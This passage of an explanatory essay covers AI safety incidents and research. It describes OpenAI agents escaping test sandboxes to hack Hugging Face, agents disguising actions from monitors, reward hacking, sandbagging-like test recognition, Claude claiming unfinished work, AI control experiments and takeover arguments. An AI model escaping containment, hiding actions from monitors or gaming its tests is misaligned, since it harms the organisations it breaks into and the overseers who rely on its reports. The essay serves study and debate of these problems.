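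This difference affects which fix would work. If agents are mainly trying to get the solutions, a developer can keep the solutions off the internet. That would have done little for agents that already had an answer but were unsure about the scorer. OpenAI plans to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, which would address both cases if it works.

### The repairs and 20 September

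OpenAI planned to more strictly isolate the computers where agents work, extend its monitoring, change the training, and set clearer rules for responding to incidents. It now requires monitoring whenever a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false; otherwise, they must pause the work.

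Under this new rule, staff need a reason to continue a test. On 27 June the test could continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, and Challenger's launch had gone ahead for much the same reason.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had improved those monitors using records of this attack, so the calculation is weak evidence of how well they would detect a different one. Staff had also received an alert two weeks before the attack but let the test continue, so more alerts would not have been enough without the new rule.

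Some of these repairs will last longer than others. A stronger barrier between agents and the internet also restrains the next model, although a more capable model may find gaps that this one missed. Changes made through training carry over less easily, so OpenAI has to repeat the training, and check that it worked, for each new model.

OpenAI slowed down while it made the changes. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release and held back its largest planned run, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It started the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. That was two days after it published its report on the attack.

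On 20 September another agent escaped while training on a search task. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

An agent had again reached the internet through a gap its developers had not known about. This escape did far less harm than the July attack, and OpenAI noticed it much sooner. In July, agents had been online for 11 days before the alert that led to their discovery. In September, monitors detected the escape within minutes, according to California's account in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. But the training did not stop automatically, and it continued for another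 two hours until human reviewers stepped in. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reported a failed automatic shutdown. The 30-minute rule starts when staff receive an alert, and the published accounts don't make clear when that was.

Five days after the escape, OpenAI paused all training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. It also said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company resumed training on 1 October, less than a week later, but did not announce this until 23 October.

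OpenAI had already cut most of the connections between its models and the outside world, keeping a few services for purposes such as logging. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found a way to some form of internet access through almost every one of those services. OpenAI patched the flaws. The agents found them in a few days, which suggests that the August repairs had missed many. Any flaws beyond the agents' abilities would have gone undetected.

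OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access. This comes closer to fixing the whole class of failures than anything it had done before, because it no longer depends on finding each route in turn, though it still depends on the barrier holding. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company says it will restore access once its safeguards justify it, but has not specified what improvements that would take. The rule also doesn't correct the models' behaviour. Customers buy agents largely to use the internet, so training has to correct that behaviour too.

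One of the flaws from the exercise was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. The flaw therefore remained on users' machines for months, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explained.

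### What emerged in the autumn

OpenAI kept finding incidents as it reviewed past activity. On 16 October, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported cases involving financial, medical and government data. The company had rated two of them critical, but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These disclosures show how much OpenAI had missed at the first step, but they don't show that the August repairs failed, because an incident that became known in October may have happened in June.

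On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had made 27 of these incidents public, and the higher count does not mean there were 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations.

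Bonta blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In its reports, OpenAI named flaws in software, monitoring, training and procedures. Both explanations can be true, because Bonta and OpenAI each traced the problem back only as far as causes they could act on. OpenAI's staff can repair the flaws it named, for example by rewriting a reward, while a state can sue a company over its decisions.

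OpenAI replied that every major AI developer had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single it out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair objection to being the only developer sued. But if every developer has the problem, it is less likely that OpenAI could have solved it by repairing one test environment.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

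Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic announced that three of its own models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, with some break-ins as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests.

If misconfiguration is the whole cause, the remedy is simply for engineers to check before every test that the agents can't reach anything real. It would also be easy to tell whether this fix had worked, unlike with a change to a model's training.

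Similar incidents had occurred when outside organizations tested OpenAI's models. In one case, OpenAI reported, the testing company Irregular had meant to keep the models offline, but a mistake in the setup let them reach the internet. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given them internet access so they could act as a real attacker would. A correct setup would have prevented the first incident but not the second.

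According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said Anthropic had also seen agents break out of test environments to cheat on tasks. So a fault in the settings can't explain all of Anthropic's incidents either. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. As with OpenAI's later disclosures, the announcement date doesn't establish whether the incident happened before or after the repairs.

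### Who may investigate

After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. Its May report had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

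According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish what happened, whether the agent tried to deceive anyone, and whether it might have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular parts of the training and judge whether the developer's remedy would remove the cause. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, search the training data and interview staff. For the most thorough investigations, they would want the developer to retrain a model with parts of the data removed. METR acknowledged that this could take months.

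Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI. The company had first planned two days in late July, then invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They read messages and records, mostly from one week in July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plan for repairs. They could describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but not how training had produced the behaviour. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The explanation of the training causes therefore comes from the company alone.

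The team had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long records of agents at work. Nobody could read all of that in six days, so the team had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The records were not entirely trustworthy either, because an agent, unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, can disguise what it is doing. About 7% of them contained places where an agent had done so, though only on a small scale.

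OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, with a few exceptions marked in the text, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had influenced some of their decisions about the text, although they stood by their findings. An accident board with a legal right to investigate has less reason to worry about this because it doesn't need an invitation.

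In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ* reports that Anthropic has given METR's researchers that level of access. These terms are closer to what METR had asked for than the earlier ones, but neither company has published a finished inquiry under them into how training led to an incident.

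On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months studying, among other things, whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls. Their work includes part of what the August inquiry had to leave out.

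But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. The terms do let Apollo explain publicly what it could not examine. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

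METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a separate pilot, and reported in October that they had found several weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

### Duties to report

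Companies can no longer decide entirely for themselves what to report to governments. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

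California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, but it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. The state sued OpenAI under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report.

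Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident or concludes that one has happened. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it, so a five-day deadline would not have sped up the disclosure. The delay came earlier, when staff saw agents breaking their limits in May and June but did not treat it as an incident. A law that also required companies to report near misses might have forced someone to decide what those sightings meant.

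None of the three laws creates a body like an air accident board. European officials can demand documents and evaluate a model themselves. California keeps companies' reports confidential but will publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027, which may at least make it possible to count incidents.

For now, researchers who want to count AI incidents depend mostly on the press. Volunteers and researchers have built up the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports of harm from AI, since 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar project. If California's figures are right, OpenAI had made public only about a third of its loss-of-control incidents by November 2026. A database of news reports would have missed most of the rest, along with any repairs that OpenAI made after them.

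## Experiments on finding and removing the causes of AI misbehaviour

OpenAI has not published an experiment that tests its explanation of the July attack, but researchers have run such experiments on other models. They train a model in a way that makes it misbehave, then test whether investigators can find the cause or whether a repair removes it. This lets them produce the fault at will, as Fritz Hager eventually could with the Therac-25. Few researchers have studied what happens to a repair in a later model.

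### Two kinds of explanation

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training, so investigators usually can't look for a faulty line of code. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that a single training example makes tiny changes to a vast number of parameters, so it is hard to tell afterwards which examples caused a behaviour.

Researchers therefore look for two kinds of explanation. One identifies the training examples or rewards that led to the behaviour. Researchers can test it by training the model again without them. The other identifies the pattern of internal activity that produces the behaviour while the model is answering. Researchers can test that by strengthening or weakening the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes. Similarly, a doctor can explain a smoker's cough by the cigarettes or by the inflamed airways.

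A developer who knows the internal pattern behind a fault can monitor or suppress that pattern in the current model. But training a new model with the same examples or rewards could produce the fault again, so preventing it in later models depends more on knowing what in the training caused it.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a real fault in OLMo 2, an openly published model, to its training data. The model complied with dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. Part of its training used pairs of answers labelled to show which was better. Xiao and Aranguri looked for pairs that matched the internal activity behind the bad behaviour. Retraining without the closest matches reduced the fault by 63%, and keeping them but switching their labels reduced it by 78%. These pairs were evidently much of the cause, though about a fifth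 of the fault remained. Outsiders can't do the same for ChatGPT or Claude, because their developers don't publish the training data.

### Searching for a planted fault

Xiao and Aranguri could search the training data, but investigators don't always have that access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could find an unknown fault in a model. They trained the model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, they trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and it then added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

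Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three identified the objective, according to United Nations University. Those three could study the model's internal activity and search its training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer can. Four teams are too few to rule out luck or skill as the explanation, but the result supports METR's request for access to training data after the Hugging Face attack.

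AI agents can do some of this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent also uncovered a hidden goal when it attempted the challenge. In *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it.

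When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which wrote many different passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining internal activity generally helped less, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The agent sometimes had useful evidence but drew no conclusion from it. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger agent might do better.

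Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in up to 87% of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave little advantage when the model had learned from example conversations and had then been trained, by the more effective method, not to confess.

Faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find than faults that researchers plant. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained for one narrow purpose each. An AI agent could often work out the purpose by comparing a model's internal activity before and after that training, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many subjects and goals, so its traces would be much weaker.

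It is also hard to measure how well investigators find natural faults, because it is often unknown what faults an ordinary model has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives this as a reason for planting faults. But a planted fault can be faint. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released with AuditBench and found that only seven clearly showed the intended behaviour, so there may have been little for an investigator to find in the other six.

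Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests the company's safety methods, wrote in September 2026 that such investigations were "starting to get really hard", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He thought investigators would need new techniques, perhaps based on models' internal activity.

### How bad code produced a villain

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (gave it a short period of extra training) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without warning that it was insecure. The model then began to misbehave in conversations that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers had not intended. It praised Nazis, for example, and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend.

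They also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. Neither had this effect in their tests, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The insecure code was therefore not the whole cause. It also seemed to matter that the assistant was giving people insecure code without telling them.

OpenAI's researchers then looked for the internal cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that divides a model's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 that had become most active after the bad training. They strengthened each in turn to see whether the model misbehaved, and narrowed the list to ten.

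The most important of these responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o had learned during its original training how such characters talk. In their account, imitating such a character made bad code or bad advice more likely, so the extra training strengthened the imitation, and the model took on the character's other traits too.

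Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. They traced these features to web documents, many of which were about villains and domination. This links the explanation based on the models' internal features to one based on their training data.

A little further training reversed the damage. After fewer than 150 examples of secure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of OpenAI's test questions. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%. These questions covered other subjects, so they were a better test of the repair than requests for code alone. But Wang and colleagues note that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and could readily provoke it.

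Monitoring the toxic persona feature may also help developers notice a fault earlier. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still found no misalignment.

### Repairs that pass the usual tests

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether three repairs still worked when a question resembled the bad training data. To test two of the repairs, they told the model to write its answer as text inside a computer program, whatever the question was about. To test the third, they told the model that the answer was for a class.

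| Model and repair | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after mixing harmless conversations into the training until 20% of it was insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, after 10,000 harmless conversations that followed the insecure code | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, after training in which users requested the insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

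Mixing in harmless examples mostly hid the fault. Retraining afterwards came much closer to removing it, although Dubiński and colleagues used far more examples than OpenAI needed in its own test. Requesting the code for teaching nearly prevented the problem in GPT-4o, where the rate was 0.3%, but did not fully prevent it in GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 result changes the meaning of Betley's earlier comparison.

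In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said he was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who knew about the recipes might think to test this, but others would have little reason to ask about fishing. Knowing which training data caused the misbehaviour therefore helps developers test a fix as well as choose one.

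### Reward hacking

Developers have known for years that models exploit mistakes in how they are scored. In 2016, an OpenAI program that was supposed to race a boat in a video game drove in circles to collect bonus points. A decade later, OpenAI found the same problem in the training behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers can fix the scoring once they see the cheating, but every new task needs its own scoring, which may have another loophole.

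In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reward hacking could lead to other misconduct. They trained models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals and to sabotage research on AI safety, although no one had trained them to do either.

Anthropic first tried ordinary safety training, in which the model learns from people's judgements of its answers in chat-like conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this removed the misconduct in chat tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A developer who ran only the chat tests would have thought the training had worked.

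Another fix, inoculation prompting, worked better. Anthropic told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that the instruction weakens this association, much as people don't think a friend is dishonest for bluffing at poker, where bluffing is allowed.

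In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. The model learned to cheat almost every time and became more willing to misbehave elsewhere, for example by framing a colleague for breaking the law. Inoculation prompting prevented the other misconduct. Closing the loopholes prevented both the cheating and the other misconduct, but developers can close only the loopholes they have found. In another replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, so its effect may depend on details of the model or the training.

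Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the lesson in advance, so that it would protect the model during later training. They had the model read about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. Developers can't assume that a model has absorbed a lesson just because it can explain and defend it.

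Inoculation prompting can also leave a hidden fault. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4.1 learned to answer as Hitler would when a question had a certain format. When they added an instruction to adopt "an unexpected character" during training, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler without that instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. Telling the models never to adopt an unexpected character could also make them call themselves Hitler.

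Anthropic's version is probably safer than this experiment suggests, because its models learn from their own answers and reason in writing before answering. Both practices reduced the problem in some of Dubiński and colleagues' other tests, though neither removed it completely.

Anthropic has since begun using inoculation prompting when training Claude. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher who used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported that the models often claimed to have finished work they had not done, and that on very hard tasks they often cheated without saying so. His experience shows that reward hacking was still common in later models, but not that inoculation prompting failed. He gave the models unusually difficult work and had no version of Claude trained without inoculation prompting for comparison. The technique is also meant to stop cheating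 from leading to other misbehaviour, not to prevent the cheating itself.

The researcher thought the main reason was that training rewards work that looks good when nobody can easily check it. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, but expected a similar problem to persist in work on which even experts disagree. If he is right about the reason, developers would have to get better at judging hard-to-check work to remove the root cause.

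### Models that recognise a test

In 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information. They had OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini read rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* reports that, on tests unlike those in training, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some rare but serious failures remained.

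This is a large improvement outside the training conditions, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that this awareness made covert actions less likely. In the extreme case, o3 would behave well whenever it recognised a test and otherwise behave exactly as before. It would then have to recognise about 97% of the tests it used to fail (1 − 0.4/13) to produce the whole improvement. Its chain of thought may reveal some of this recognition, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

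The researchers acknowledged that training might remove the behaviour or "just teach the model to conceal it better", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*. The two outcomes would look the same from outside, because training against a visible sign of misconduct can remove the sign without stopping the misconduct.

The experiment did not establish what in the original training had led to covert actions, or test the repair in a later model. OpenAI's agents still disguised some of their actions in July 2026, but OpenAI has not said whether those agents received the 2025 training, so their behaviour can't be used to judge how well it works.

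### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could devise their own fixes for AI misbehaviour. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten known failures, including flattery, deception and reward hacking, mostly in small open models. For each failure, five agents had up to two days to propose ways to retrain the model, try each one for about 30 minutes, and compare the results.

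The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and on models with up to 4.7 times as many parameters. These methods helped with almost every failure in longer conversations designed to provoke misconduct. The agents needed several different tests to achieve this, because when they worked towards only one, the improvement did not carry over to others.

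The repairs were far from complete. In two runs on flattery, the agents closed about 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Their best methods still beat those of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could make well over a hundred attempts.

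In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 helped repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full safety training scored 72%. Developers might therefore be able to use one model to repair the next.

The agents searched for training methods that improved the scores, so they could succeed without finding out why a model had failed. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported as best came from cheating.

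Applying the methods to larger models partly tests the fourth step. It shows that a developer can repeat a repair on another model, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survived long reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training in which Anthropic's models had learned to cheat.

The method also requires tests that reliably reveal a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in research without such tests, people and AI agents could overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that a model was safe. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that researchers have already described well.

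### Fixes without understanding

Doctors have often cured diseases without knowing how the cure worked. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave different remedies to 12 sailors with scurvy, and the two who received oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The British navy began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. AI developers can also test a repair on many questions and use it if it works, even if nobody can explain every change it makes to the parameters. They can run such a test in hours and repeat it on copies of the model, which doctors can't do with patients.

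Developers can combine several repairs in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example of ten safety methods that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together once in ten billion times, but if they all fail under the same conditions, using ten is no safer than using one. They compared seven approaches to making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses, based on reasoning about how the methods work rather than on measurements.

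The history of scurvy also shows what can happen when people change a remedy they don't understand. In the 1860s the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Few people noticed that the limes worked less well, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors ate fresh food more often. In 1875 a British expedition took lime juice to the Arctic, and many of its men developed scurvy. AI developers change their models far more often than the navy changed its remedy, so they need to retest old fixes in each new model, including in the kinds of work where the fault first appeared.

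## The dispute over whether AI can be made safe by learning from failures

Many AI developers hope that repairs they only partly understand will work, just as lemon juice protected British sailors for decades although nobody could explain why. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-founder and the president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think relying on such repairs could get everyone killed. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, an AI that could out-think all of humanity together and that does not exist yet. They argue that today's developers can't learn much from their failures, and that a failure by a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

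### The alchemists

The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, makes the case against today's developers roughly as follows:

1. People can learn from an early failure if their plan was already close to working, because the failure then points to a particular fault.
2. NASA was that close in 1967. It traced the probable causes of the Apollo 1 fire and changed the spacecraft, and six of the seven missions it later sent to land on the Moon succeeded.
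3. AI developers are not that close. When a model does something nobody wanted, they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what produced it.
4. Their failures therefore don't show them what to change.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to alchemists who saw their colleagues go mad from some poison. The alchemists didn't know that the poison was mercury, so they kept handling it. Their modern example is chatbots that still flattered users in August 2025, months after the problem had become notorious. They write that nobody has analysed, or can analyse, in detail what goes wrong inside the AI in such cases.

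The third premise is more accurate about common practice than about what is possible. OpenAI named a likely cause of GPT-4o's flattery. Researchers have traced some other faults to particular training examples or to patterns of activity inside a model, though mostly faults they already knew how to provoke. Developers know more than the alchemists did, but they can rarely trace a fault as far as NASA's engineers traced the fire.

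The first premise is also too simple. The Comet was close to working, and its engineers understood aircraft well, but they needed a second crash to find the cause of the first.

### An Apollo-style repair for AI

The Apollo 1 fire supports the argument less than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because NASA never identified the spark with certainty. Its engineers made the cabin safer by removing the conditions that had let a spark kill the crew. Similarly, the alchemists could have worked in the open air, where they would have breathed in less mercury vapour and less of most other poisonous fumes, even without knowing which was harming them.

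The equivalent for AI would be to make it hard for an agent to do harm, even if nobody knows why it tries to. Most parts of NASA's repair have a rough counterpart in AI.

| In the Apollo cabin | Nearest counterpart for AI agents | Why the counterpart is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| NASA replaced most of the flammable material | Developers cut off the internet, passwords and shared services | Customers buy agents largely to use such things |
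| NASA diluted the oxygen on the launch pad | Monitors watch what agents do, so that they have little chance to act unseen | Agents can learn to disguise their actions |
| The new hatch opened within seconds | An automatic shutdown stops the agent | OpenAI's training did not stop automatically on 20 September |
| Engineers set fire to a full-scale mock-up | Developers have agents attack the barriers around them | A later model may attack more skilfully |

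In 2023 researchers at Redwood Research ran an experiment much like NASA's test fires. They had GPT-4 play a saboteur who hid flaws in computer programs, then tested whether a weaker model and a small amount of human checking could stop it. Researchers in this field, known as AI control, assume that a model may be hostile and test whether the safeguards would still work. Developers can therefore make progress on safety before they can explain a model's motives.

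But AI agents can look for ways around a barrier, which a fire can't do. When OpenAI blocked its agents' routes to the internet in early July, the agents found a new one within two days. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that harmful behaviour by AI requires, as NASA's engineers had for fire. If a barrier stops today's model, that is good evidence only that it will stop models of similar ability. The Apollo method works as long as developers can build a barrier that the model can't defeat, and Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly worried about models that could defeat any barrier people could build.

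### The first critical try

The second argument applies even if developers can trace every fault. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky listed problems that he thought people were not on course to solve in time "on the first critical try", meaning the first time a mistake would kill everyone. He did not claim that the problems were impossible to solve in principle.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that earlier tests might not help. Developers can survive a failed test only while the AI is unable to overpower humanity. An AI that could really take over would also have an option that the tested AI never had, so good behaviour in the tests may not continue. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a good dictator by letting him play dictator of a small town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his behaviour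 there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that could actually take over. Developers could also study an AI's internal activity and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rest on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested under those conditions. Even excellent theories can fail under untested conditions. Newton's laws gave accurate predictions for two centuries, but an engineer who used them to steer a spacecraft at close to the speed of light would miss the target.

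Yudkowsky developed the point with examples from space probes in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). In 1982 engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could never send another to correct the mistake. NASA later lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapour had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and then exploded. NASA had learned much from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but it had not learned enough to prevent this failure, though it could still build another probe afterwards.

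### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's research on making language models follow human intentions, accepts that there will be a critical try. But in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that nobody can learn anything useful from earlier failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments on weaker models. He also expects AI to speed up safety research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, partly because checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

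Yudkowsky denies that he held the second claim. In a 2026 essay, he accepts that people learn from weaker systems, but asks whether they will learn enough before the critical try. He gives the example of France, which used the lessons of the First World War to build the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its border with Germany. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest instead. French soldiers could survive many small mistakes, but their country had only one chance to get the whole defence right.

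The dispute is therefore about degree, as several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. One of them, Samuel Marks, whose team at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a model, thinks each new level of AI capability brings some risk of an irreversible disaster. He also thinks that work on weaker models can substantially reduce that risk, and that Yudkowsky has not answered the best arguments for this.

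As an invented example, suppose the risk of such a disaster is 1% for the next generation of models and doubles with each generation after that. Over six generations, the total risk is about 51%. If the lessons from each generation cancel the doubling, the risk stays at 1% each time and the total is about 6%. In either case, humanity gets no second chance after a disaster. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and neither historical analogies nor experiments on today's models can settle the question.

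### Many shots or one

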